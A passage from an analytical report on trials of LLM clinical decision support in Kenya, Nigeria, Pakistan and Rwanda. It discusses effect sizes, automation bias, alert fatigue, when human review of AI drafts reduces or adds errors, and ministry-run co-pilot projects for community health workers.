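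The same data can point in both directions, probably because the groups with and without the tool had different shares of patients from each clinic. Suppose one clinic has sicker patients, and 4% of treatments there fail without the tool and 3% with it. At a second clinic, 1% fail without it and 0.75% with it. The tool prevents a quarter of failures at both. If officers with the tool see 600 patients at the first clinic and 400 at the second, they have 18 + 3 = 21 failures per 1,000 patients. If officers without it see 300 and 700, they have 12 + 7 = 19. The tool reduces failures at each clinic, but the group using it has more failures overall, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

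Patient numbers in the Kenyan trial were just as uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, they saw 90 and 585. The statistical model allows each clinic and each officer to have their own underlying failure rate, so it mostly compares like with like and keeps one busy officer with unusual results from dominating the total. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still fragile, because 196 failures spread over 103 officers come to about two each. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their method pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

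The trial rules out a large effect. The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Several features of the trial may have hidden part of a benefit. Officers could ignore the advice, and they fully followed only about a fifth of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel examined. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other. Some in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study, and anything they learned from it would have made the two groups more alike from the start.

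The notes improved again. The panel read the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But specific decisions differed little between the groups. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group. Officers with the tool diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they checked, compared with 5.5% without it, and recognised malnutrition in 38% of the children assessed for it, compared with 36%. Chance could account for each of these differences, and some of the groups were small. But if treatment plans had become much better, some of these percentages should have differed more.

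The LLM cost $0.04 per patient, excluding the electronic record, the work of connecting the software to it, and staff training. After adjustment, antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, possibly because officers chose cheaper drugs. This saving more than covered the LLM's fee. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

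### Why a clear answer would take more than 100,000 patients

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a warning box. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, explained in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients would recover anyway, so even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may change few outcomes.

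Deaths and hospital admissions matter more and are rarer still. There were 17 in the comparison group and 14 in the AI group, or roughly 4 and 3 per 1,000 patients. If those were the true rates, the tool would prevent a quarter of these events, and a trial with 4,700 patients in each group would expect about 19 events and 14. Chance alone typically shifts the gap between two counts of that size by about 6, so a gap of 5 would be almost no evidence of an effect. With 55,000 patients in each group, the expected counts would be 220 and 165. That gap of 55 is nearly three times the typical chance variation of about 20, so a trial of that size would detect the difference about four times out of five.

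That makes 110,000 patients in total, without allowing for the tendency of patients of the same officer to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues give a figure of more than 100,000, based on simulations by two outside academics. They decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and chief AI officer at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 patients.

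### A doctor who examines the same patients

Another way to judge a clinician's plan is to have a second, better-trained clinician examine the patient too. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this method at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The 21 clinicians studied were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma. They normally work under a nurse or doctor, but in rural public clinics they are often the main care providers.

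Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who took a history, examined the patient and wrote a plan for which tests to order and what to prescribe depending on the results. The worker then sent the notes to an LLM, read its feedback and wrote a revised plan. Next, a doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the patient, so neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the doctor had ordered them.

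Afterwards, usually that evening or the next day, the doctor judged the original plan and the revised one. The plans were labelled A and B in random order, and the doctor didn't know which was which. Because of a software error, the original plan always came first for the first few weeks, so Abaluck and colleagues based their analysis of the doctors' judgements on 450 patients who came after the fix. The doctors correctly guessed which plan was AI-assisted somewhat more often than chance, but accounting for their guesses barely changed the results.

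After seeing the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care. The examining doctors found some error in 64% of the original plans, but the share was only about one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, while the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. There was weak evidence that the share of the most harmful plans fell by about one point from 2.9%.

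Three academic doctors in Kano also reviewed the written notes of 59 patients, with two reading each case. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. For the same patients, the examining doctors found errors in 93% of the original plans and only about 4 points fewer in the revised ones, again a difference that could be chance. Abaluck and colleagues had picked these patients because the examining doctors had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans, so the percentages don't describe ordinary visits and are useful mainly for comparing the two groups of doctors.

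Much of it came from patients with high blood pressure. The LLM's feedback led health workers to do more about the condition, and the academic doctors gave this more credit than the examining doctors did. It's unclear from the study which group was right. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better, but the examining doctors had talked to the patients and may have doubted that someone who came about a painful leg would keep taking blood-pressure tablets.

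The laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, showed little benefit from the LLM. Of 49 patients whose blood tests pointed to anaemia, the health workers had requested a test for four before the feedback and for five after it. For urinary tract infection, the numbers were two and three out of 15. The LLM's advice led to 27 more anaemia tests, which found one more patient with the condition. It did reduce unnecessary testing for malaria. The health workers had wanted to test about half of patients for it, in a season when fewer than 3% had it. Across the three conditions, treatment matched the test results no more often after the feedback. The doctors' judgement was fallible too, since they had ordered the test for only four of the 49 patients with anaemia.

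### What a record leaves out

A reviewer who reads a record can judge whether the plan follows from the notes, but not whether the notes describe the patient accurately. If the clinical officer writes "mild cough, breathing normal" without having counted the girl's breaths, a plan to treat a cold will look right to the reviewer. Software that prompts for more detail will usually make the record look better, whether the officer goes back and counts or just adds a line. In the Kenyan trial, officers could also copy parts of the LLM's suggestions into their notes, so the panel that scored the notes may have been grading some of the LLM's writing.

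Korom and colleagues raise a similar problem. They had both doctors and two newer OpenAI models grade the records, and the models' grades showed larger gains, with treatment errors down by 22% and 19% instead of 13%. One possible reason is that the officers had spent weeks adjusting their notes until an LLM no longer flagged problems, and another LLM then rated the notes highly. But the models may have been more consistent graders, since they agreed with individual doctors slightly more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

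In Kano, missing information explained only part of the problem. Abaluck and colleagues reran the LLM on the same health workers' plans, this time giving it the examining doctors' description of each patient's symptoms and signs. Its advice on laboratory tests came closer to the doctors' decisions, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

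A trial in Pakistan shows how well AI assistance can do when the patient information has already been collected. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore university LUMS, led the study, released as the preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The 60 enrolled doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. Qazi's team then gave them 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases, with a randomly chosen group allowed to use GPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Experts marked the answers for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for the others, and the two groups took about the same time per case.

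This is a very large gain, but the trial used written cases, which already contain the breathing rate. The doctors did not have to think of counting it, persuade a crying child to sit still or decide what to leave out of the notes. They could also ask GPT-4o anything before they had a plan, so the trial did not test checking as Penda does it.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it, though doctors did better in 31% of cases. Qazi attributes these cases to warning signs and contextual details that the AI missed. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found almost no benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. The 50 doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The training in Pakistan may explain some of the difference between the trials. The Pakistani doctors without AI also scored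 much lower than Goh's did, which left more room for improvement, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because the trials used different cases.

The measured benefit seems to shrink as the assessor gets closer to the patient. It is largest on written cases, smaller when doctors review the records of real visits, and close to nothing when a doctor has examined the same person. The studies differ in too many other ways for this to be proof, but it is a good reason to read Penda's 16% and 13% as reductions in the errors that a reader of the record can see. Some of those reductions will be real changes in care, like the referral of the baby with the heart defect, but reviewing the notes can't show how many.

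Better notes have some value, because the next clinician who sees the girl will know what happened this time. A ministry that wants to know whether decisions have improved should still have a doctor re-examine a sample of patients. This takes hundreds of patients instead of 100,000, because it compares two plans for the same person. In Kano the doctor treated everyone, so this method can't show whether patients recover faster and would only complement a large trial.

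### Private clinics and an older model

All the patients in these studies went to private clinics. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, gives them feedback and had used electronic records for years before AI Consult arrived. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this left less room for improvement than in a clinic with fewer resources, so a public clinic might gain more. But it might gain less if its staff could not use the tool during visits. Some of Penda's officers used to write their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and Penda had to coach them to type during the visit so that the alerts came in time. A public clinic with paper records would have to make that change and buy computers as well. In Kano, the health workers knew that researchers were watching them and that their plans would not be carried out, so they were under no pressure from patients who wanted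 a particular drug.

Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, and much stronger models are now available. A stronger model would probably give fewer poor recommendations. Njeri told NPR that the tool's advice was helpful about half the time and seldom wrong the rest of the time, so there is room for better advice. But in Pakistan, GPT-4o did better on its own than the doctors it was assisting, which suggests that the model's knowledge was not the main limit there. A newer model in the same design would still receive only what the officer types, and the officer could still dismiss its alerts. Penda can replace the model without rebuilding AI Consult. However, it chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, and if a model reasons for longer before answering, its warning could arrive after the officer has explained the treatment to the girl's mother.

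## When human review removes errors and when it adds them

A stronger model would make fewer mistakes at Penda's clinics, leaving the officers fewer to catch. A clinician who reviews a model's answers can correct its mistakes, but she may also change an answer that was right. Plans to keep a clinician in the loop usually assume that her review makes decisions safer. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they aren't always.

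### How good the reviewer has to be

Take the drafting design, in which the officer approves or changes the AI's plan. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that she fixes, and f the share of right drafts that she spoils. Two kinds of error are left after her review: the wrong drafts she let through, e(1 − c), and the right drafts she spoiled, (1 − e)f. So:

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

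This is lower than e, the error rate without review, only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, meaning that she fixes more drafts than she spoils.

Suppose she fixes half of the wrong drafts (c = 0.5) and spoils one right draft in fifty (f = 0.02). If the software is wrong in 8% of cases, then among 1,000 children there are 80 wrong drafts. She fixes 40 of them and spoils about 18 of the 920 right ones, which leaves 58 errors, or 5.8%. Now suppose the ministry installs a model that is wrong in only 1% of cases. She fixes 5 of the 10 wrong drafts and spoils about 20 of the 990 right ones, which leaves 25 errors, or 2.5%, compared with 10 from the software alone.

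The officer's abilities were the same in both cases. With those abilities, her review stops helping once the software's error rate falls below about 3.8%. Review reduces errors only when c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, so a more accurate AI needs a reviewer who is better at telling wrong drafts from right ones. At an error rate of 8%, she must be more than 11.5 times as likely to change a wrong draft as a right one. At 1%, she must be more than 99 times as likely, so if she still catches half of the errors, she must spoil fewer than about one right draft in 200.

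The formula counts every error as equally bad, which favours the software if the officer catches the dangerous errors and adds only small ones. In the second example she fixes 5 errors and adds 20, so her review still reduces total harm if the errors she fixes are, on average, more than about four times as harmful as the ones she adds. A missed pneumonia may well be that much worse than an unnecessary bottle of cough syrup. A ministry that defends review on these grounds should find out which errors its reviewers catch.

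### When the worker plans first

In the checking design, the officer already has a plan, and the software's comments matter only if she acts on them. Suppose the software makes g helpful and b unhelpful comments per patient, and she accepts a share p of the helpful ones and q of the unhelpful ones. Her plan then gets better gp times and worse bq times per patient, so checking helps if gp is greater than bq.

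An officer who stops paying attention and clicks past every comment the AI makes on her plan keeps her own plan and loses only time, whereas one who approves every plan the AI drafts also accepts its errors. Having the AI check plans is therefore the safer design when the software is unreliable. It also limits what a very good model can achieve, because its good advice is lost when the officer ignores it.

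In the trial at Penda, clinical officers often did not fully follow good advice. Agweyu and colleagues report that a panel of family doctors rated 1,000 of the LLM's outputs that had come with a red alert. The panel judged 49% definitely safe and appropriate and 42% mostly so, was neutral on 4%, and found 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

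The panel approved of 918 of the 1,000 outputs. Even if the officers had refused all 82 of the others, at least 150 of their 232 outright refusals must have been of advice that the panel approved of. The panel also criticised 716 responses, far more than the 232 refusals, so it must often have faulted officers who had followed the advice in part. The officers' problem here was a low p. By the panel's standard, b was much smaller than g, and an officer who did everything the red alerts suggested would have accepted about 22 pieces of sound advice for each unsound one.

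There are reasons to think the officers did better than this. The panel saw only the records, which may have left out, for example, that a mother had no money for the test. Its members also read the LLM's advice before judging the officers' response, and may have been biased towards that advice. Advice can also be appropriate without making much difference. The trial could not establish that patients of officers with the tool had fewer treatment failures. That would be odd if the officers had been ignoring many vital warnings, but perhaps not if many of the alerts concerned gaps in the notes.

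In Kano the LLM's advice was much more mixed. Abaluck and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, to identify each recommended change in the feedback on 658 patients and label whether following it would bring the health worker's plan closer to that of the doctor who examined the same patient. There were 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which about 53% would have brought the plan closer and 35% would have moved it further away. The direction of the rest was unclear.

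Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. They accepted 37% of those that would have brought them closer to the doctor's judgement and 34% of those that would have taken them further away. If they had chosen at random at the same overall rate, both figures would have been 34%. Their judgement therefore gained them about seven changes per 100 patients over random choice. Measured in counts per 100 patients, they did much better with some kinds of advice than with others.

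| Type of recommendation | Closer to the doctor's plan: made | accepted | Further from it: made | accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 49 | 25 | 43 | 15 |
| Laboratory tests | 37 | 18 | 49 | 22 |
| Advice to the patient | 36 | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| History and examination notes | 73 | 18 | 22 | 5 |
| All types | 198 | 74 | 132 | 44 |

Health workers were somewhat able to tell good prescribing advice from bad, and they were quite good at rejecting unsuitable advice to patients. They could barely tell good suggestions about laboratory tests from bad ones, and because most of the LLM's test suggestions were wrong, following some of them made the plans slightly worse.

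Good changes outnumbered bad ones overall, by 74 to 44 per 100 patients, so the condition for checking to help was met. But if the workers had accepted all the advice, the count would have been 198 to 132, a larger gain. Their selection therefore contributed little, although the researchers had told them that the LLM could be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. These counts are not enough reason for a ministry to tell workers to obey the software, because they give the same weight to a note about a cough as to a dangerous drug, and the doctor's plan is an imperfect standard. The workers reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of visits, possibly because they had to write an explanation each time. In the exit survey, 56% said that the LLM had sometimes made errors and 89% said that they trusted its advice.

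### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. It lowers c in the drafting design and raises q in the checking design. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest test with an LLM, a trial in Pakistan. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

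Doctors who received only sound recommendations averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received a mixture of sound and flawed recommendations averaged 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the other group, an adjusted gap of 18 points. These averages include the cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the fall in correct diagnoses on the three cases with flawed advice was about 37 points.

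All of the doctors had 20 hours of AI training, like those in the earlier Pakistani trial, so training alone is not enough protection. Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted them. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with advice that was wrong half the time than they would have with no advice. In practice, an LLM should also be wrong much less often, and doctors who saw that many errors might grow suspicious.

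An experiment with mammograms comes close to measuring c and f. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

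The least experienced readers corrected 20% of the wrong suggestions (c = 0.20) and, if every wrong rating beside a right suggestion counts as a spoiled one, spoiled 20% of the right ones (f = 0.20). Since 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong (e = 0.30), the formula gives an error rate of 38% after their review, compared with 30% for the suggestions alone. Review by the most experienced readers gives 29%, barely better than no review. These percentages don't carry over to a real programme, because the researchers invented the suggestions and a health service would not buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But c and f depended heavily on who did the reviewing, and clinics without specialists, which have the most to gain from AI, will usually have to give the task to less experienced staff.

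Human review also depends on how easily the reviewer can check an answer. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output gets harder to check. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal and wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people managed without AI. If a draft diagnosis of pneumonia is based on the coughing girl's rate of 44 breaths a minute, the clinical officer can count the breaths again in a minute, but the officer has no quick way to check a suggestion of a rare blood disorder based on a pattern of symptoms.

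### Too many alerts and too few errors

The opposite failure is alert fatigue, in which workers who have seen many unnecessary warnings begin to dismiss all of them, including the ones that matter. This lowers both p and q in the checking design. At the rate the LLM produced recommendations in Kano, a clinical officer with sixty patients would receive about 225 a day and need time to judge each one. Roughly 119 would be helpful, 79 unhelpful and the rest unclear. The researchers had instructed the LLM to be concise and stick to the most important issues, but 44% of the health workers still found it too wordy.

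Agweyu and colleagues did not measure why Penda's officers refused advice. Fatigue is only one possible reason, along with patients' wishes, the cost of tests and disagreement with the advice. Officers' habits can also improve, as they did when Penda coached them.

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, because it is hard to keep searching carefully for something that is almost never there. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer checks 200 drafts a day, she will see about two wrong ones. She learns from the other 198 that approving is safe, and she gets no feedback on the errors she misses. If c, the share of wrong drafts she corrects, fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in the earlier example and f, the share of right drafts she makes wrong, stayed the same, the error rate after review would be 2.8% instead of 2.5%. The effect is small because she was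 already adding most of the errors herself. But a reviewer who has stopped looking will also change fewer right drafts. If both c and f fall to zero, the error rate returns to the software's own 1%, which is lower than it was with her help, and the review takes staff time without correcting any errors.

Most trials cannot detect changes in how health workers respond to a tool over time, because they compare workers with and without the tool and report one average. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people assisted by algorithms and found that only 51 examined how behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose separately measuring the effect on first use, how that effect changes as people get used to the tool, and how people perform when they lose it. Suppose a warning box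 cuts treatment errors by five percentage points in the first week, but the benefit shrinks to one point after officers stop reading it. A trial that reported an average of three points would lead a ministry to expect too much from the following year.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that would give some workers the tool throughout, give others none, and start or stop it for the rest on staggered dates. The method suits software that gives a single recommendation and doesn't change during the trial. LLMs often meet neither condition, although Wang and Baiocchi think the same ideas apply to them.

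### People and AI deciding together

These problems also occur outside medicine. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments in which people and AI worked on the same task, and found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when they were worse. This is what the formula predicts, since review is less likely to help when the software is accurate or the reviewer is weak. Most of the experiments used tools that predate today's LLMs, so the result doesn't settle how well clinicians do with current ones.

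Later work on clinicians and LLMs has had more mixed results but has not reversed the earlier findings. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the medical studies and found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone. Documentation improved, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. Three studies that measured time found no overall saving. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

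A JAMA essay covered by Medical Economics argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats people and AI together, and that in parts of medicine doctors who oversee AI might make care worse. The data fit this as a tendency rather than a law, because a weaker partner can still help if she knows something the software doesn't, as Njeri did once she had listened to the baby's heart. The experiments that mostly favour the AI use written cases, where both partners read the same text, so the human has no such advantage.

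In one trial, doctors with AI came close to the AI's own score. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs, list the disagreements and comment on both. Doctors scored 75% without AI, and 82% or 85% with it, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, but its lead over doctors with AI was small enough that it could have been due to chance. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, found almost no benefit from an ordinary LLM, so the way the software presents its advice may account for part of the gain, though the doctors in the later trial were also more used to AI.

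### Changing the design

A common proposal is for clinicians to plan before they see any AI advice, as they do under checking, in the hope that they will notice when the AI's answer is worse than their own. Everett and colleagues tested this. Doctors who planned first scored 82% and doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher.

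Planning first protected some of the doctors' own judgement. After they read the AI's second opinion, their scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, a better ratio than in Kano, although these were paper cases. But the AI in this trial was mostly right, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy. An independent plan should help when the AI is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in its advice. A trial that compared the same two orders of work and planted errors, as the Pakistani study did, would test this much better.

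They also found that the doctor's plan can influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the cases where it had seen them first and 3% of those where it had not, despite instructions to disregard the doctor's answer. Some of the overlap may come from agreement on obvious diagnoses, but the AI's second opinion adds nothing when it copies the doctor's. Penda's software reads the officer's diagnosis as well as her notes, so it may be influenced in the same way. A developer could have the model assess the notes alone before it sees her plan, but this would require a second request to the model for each patient.

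Sending fewer alerts should raise p, because workers would have more time and more reason to read each one. In Kano, leaving out the recommendations on laboratory tests would have removed a quarter of the suggestions and, by the researchers' measure, left the plans slightly closer to the doctors'. This calculation uses counts from one study and assumes that workers would have treated the remaining advice in the same way. Penda relaxed its red-alert threshold, but this does not test whether fewer alerts lead to better decisions. The risk is that the software will hold back an important warning.

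Software can also show how uncertain it is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

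The result is encouraging, but the benefit could be quite small, and the design doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Each rating was the average from three LLMs of different families. Other models may easily detect an error a researcher has planted but be worse at detecting one they would make themselves. Penda's colours don't show how likely the software is to be right.

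A reliable signal of uncertainty would also let a ministry decide which cases to review. Suppose the software that is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases marks 100 cases as uncertain, including 6 of the errors. If the officer reviews only those 100, she fixes 3 errors and adds errors to about 2 correct drafts, so about 9 errors remain. Reviewing all 1,000 would leave 25, and reviewing none would leave 10. Under selective review, no one would check the decisions for the other 900 patients, so for them this is a replacement design.

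Showing the software's reasoning has had less success. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a biased answer from an LLM often kept their own answer unchanged or did worse, and seeing the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce the effect. A fluent explanation can persuade people even when the answer is wrong.

The last proposal is to slip test cases with known answers into a reviewer's queue. Both Pakistani trials used planted errors to measure how doctors respond, but neither tested whether regular planted errors keep reviewers alert. They plausibly would, because they make errors less rare and can show reviewers what they missed. The stronger reason to use them is that they measure c, which a clinic otherwise can't know without having someone re-examine patients. If a ministry plants 100 wrong drafts and reviewers catch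 50, c is probably between 0.4 and 0.6. Planted right drafts measure f, but more of them are needed, because at a rate of 2% reviewers would spoil only about ten of 500.

The planted drafts have to look like ordinary ones, and the system must block them before they reach a pharmacy. Written cases are easier to plant in a telemedicine queue than in a consultation, where the officer has a real child in front of her. Once a ministry knows c, f and the software's own error rate, it could reduce review in steps as the figures justify it, much as Utah plans to do in its trial of AI prescribing. It could instead keep reviewing a task if its staff catch enough dangerous errors to be worth their time.

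## Co-pilots run by ministries of health: community workers, telemedicine and helplines

Penda's clinical officers are trained clinicians with colleagues nearby. Health ministries want to give AI to many more workers, many of whom have only brief training and work alone. Officials and donors often describe a signed agreement in the same terms as a working service, so the table separates the two.

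| Project | What the software does | Stage | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, phone record for community health workers | Fixed rules suggest treatment or referral (no AI) | In use by some workers | Referral rates before and after |
| Rwanda, LLM for community health workers | Answers questions, suggests referrals | Research | Ratings of written answers |
| Rwanda, AI in more than 50 clinics | Supports clinicians' decisions | Announced January 2026 | Plan |
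| India, eSanjeevani telemedicine | Suggests diagnoses to doctors | In national use since 2023 | Mostly counts of consultations |
| Kenya, AI for community health promoters | Guides decisions, manages data | Announced | Plan |
| Uganda, fever surveillance | Assesses fever cases | Pilot in four districts | Agreement with workers |
| Nigeria, telephone hotline | Answers workers' questions by voice | Trial began June 2025 | Protocol |

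### Rwanda's phone record

Rwanda has nearly 60,000 community health workers, and the first software its health ministry introduced for them contains no AI. Under the paper system, workers filled in several forms for different diseases and carried the results to a health centre. The ministry's phone app keeps one record for each patient and guides the worker through a fixed list of questions. For the girl with the cough and fever, it would ask about danger signs, prompt a malaria test, and then tell the worker to treat her or refer her. The app had reached 1,500 workers by December 2024, according to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025).

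*Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers-led digital integrated diseases screening*, by Ngabonziza, Suleiman and colleagues, tested a version that covers malaria, pneumonia, tuberculosis and diarrhoea. It compared 3,060 patients from April to July 2024 with about 33,000 from the same months of 2023, when workers still used paper. The share of patients referred to a health facility fell from 59% to 45%.

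Much of that fall comes from one district, Rwamagana, where the referral rate dropped from 80% to 33%. Without Rwamagana, the rate fell from 55% to 47%. The 2024 patients also came only from the villages in the pilot, so they may have differed from the 2023 patients in ways unrelated to the app.

Fewer referrals are an improvement only if the patients who stayed in the village didn't need the health centre. Ngabonziza and colleagues report no evidence of harm to these patients, but they measured effectiveness only by the share of patients referred and the share of referred patients who went. Under the app's rules, people with symptoms of tuberculosis should go to a health facility for testing, yet of the 431 people it flagged for tuberculosis, workers managed 318 in the community. Some may have had a harmless cough, but the study can't show how many had the disease.

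Fixed rules also leave out whatever their designers didn't foresee. A worker can't record that the girl's mother is coughing too unless the app asks. This is the main reason Rwanda is interested in LLMs, which can take in a whole conversation.

### 5,609 questions from community workers

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of LLMs on such workers' questions. For the study, 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts described cases typical of their work and added a question for a clinician. They spoke into a phone app in Kinyarwanda, the main national language. Over three weeks they recorded 7,143 questions, of which local nurses accepted 5,609.

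Fourteen Rwandan general practitioners, six senior nurses and five LLMs then wrote answers. For a random sample of questions, six senior doctors scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, including agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and fit with Rwandan conditions. They dropped 18 questions on which they could not resolve their disagreements, leaving 506.

Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.48. All five models scored higher than the local clinicians on every quality. Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners, and at least 0.38 points higher on each quality. The clinicians did worst on family planning, where general practitioners averaged 3.42 and nurses 3.24, while Gemini-2 averaged at least 4.32 on every topic.

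The gap probably exaggerates the difference in medical knowledge. Rutunda and colleagues noticed that the raters seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones. General practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. A busy doctor who writes "give amoxicillin, see her again in two days" may also know the six warning signs that a model would add. The longer answer is still more useful to a worker who doesn't know the warning signs, provided she has time to read it.

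On the 105 questions tested in Kinyarwanda, four of the five models scored only 0.15 points lower on average than in English and still scored higher than the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable. Kinyarwanda answers cost more, at $0.0044 each compared with $0.0035 in English, because the models split Kinyarwanda text into more tokens, the small units of text that companies charge for. An answer cost $5.43 from a general practitioner and $3.80 from a nurse. Rutunda and colleagues think these prices are higher than normal because they were consulting fees.

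The small loss was measured on text that linguists had corrected. They checked the automatic transcripts against the recordings before any model received them, then corrected the English translations. Only 586 of 2,784 questions translated by the first program needed no correction, compared with 2,711 of about 2,800 for GPT-4o, which replaced it. A live service would have no linguists, so its errors would also include the speech software's transcription mistakes.

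The questions were also better than most that a service would receive. The researchers had trained the workers to give the patient's age, symptoms and history, along with their own assessment. The nurses rejected about a fifth of the recordings, partly because they lacked information a clinician would need. As in the trials with written cases, people had done much of the difficult work before the model received the question.

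Good answers therefore don't necessarily lead to better care. The worker has to recognise that she needs advice, describe the child correctly, understand the reply and follow it. The clinic must have the drug, and the mother must give all the doses. Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that a single question and answer doesn't reflect daily practice, and that workers who ignore the advice could cancel the benefit. In the Kano trial, the examining doctors found little improvement in the health workers' plans, and Abaluck and colleagues concluded that such support for frontline workers is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries.

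### Referrals in two districts

A second Rwandan study is closer to real care because it uses actual consultations. Menon and colleagues planned to recruit 50 workers at random in each of two northern districts, Nyabihu and Musanze, and to record 800 visits by patients with a new complaint. More than 900 workers in Nyabihu already used the phone app, while those in Musanze still used paper.

The worker's phone records the visit. Software transcribes the Kinyarwanda and translates it into English, and the researchers remove the worker's decision from the transcript. GPT-4 decides whether to refer the patient, lists five possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. A panel of three general practitioners reads the same transcript and independently decides whether the patient should have been referred. The main result will be how often the worker and GPT-4 each match the panel. Researchers call this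 a silent trial because the workers never see GPT-4's output, so it can't affect treatment.

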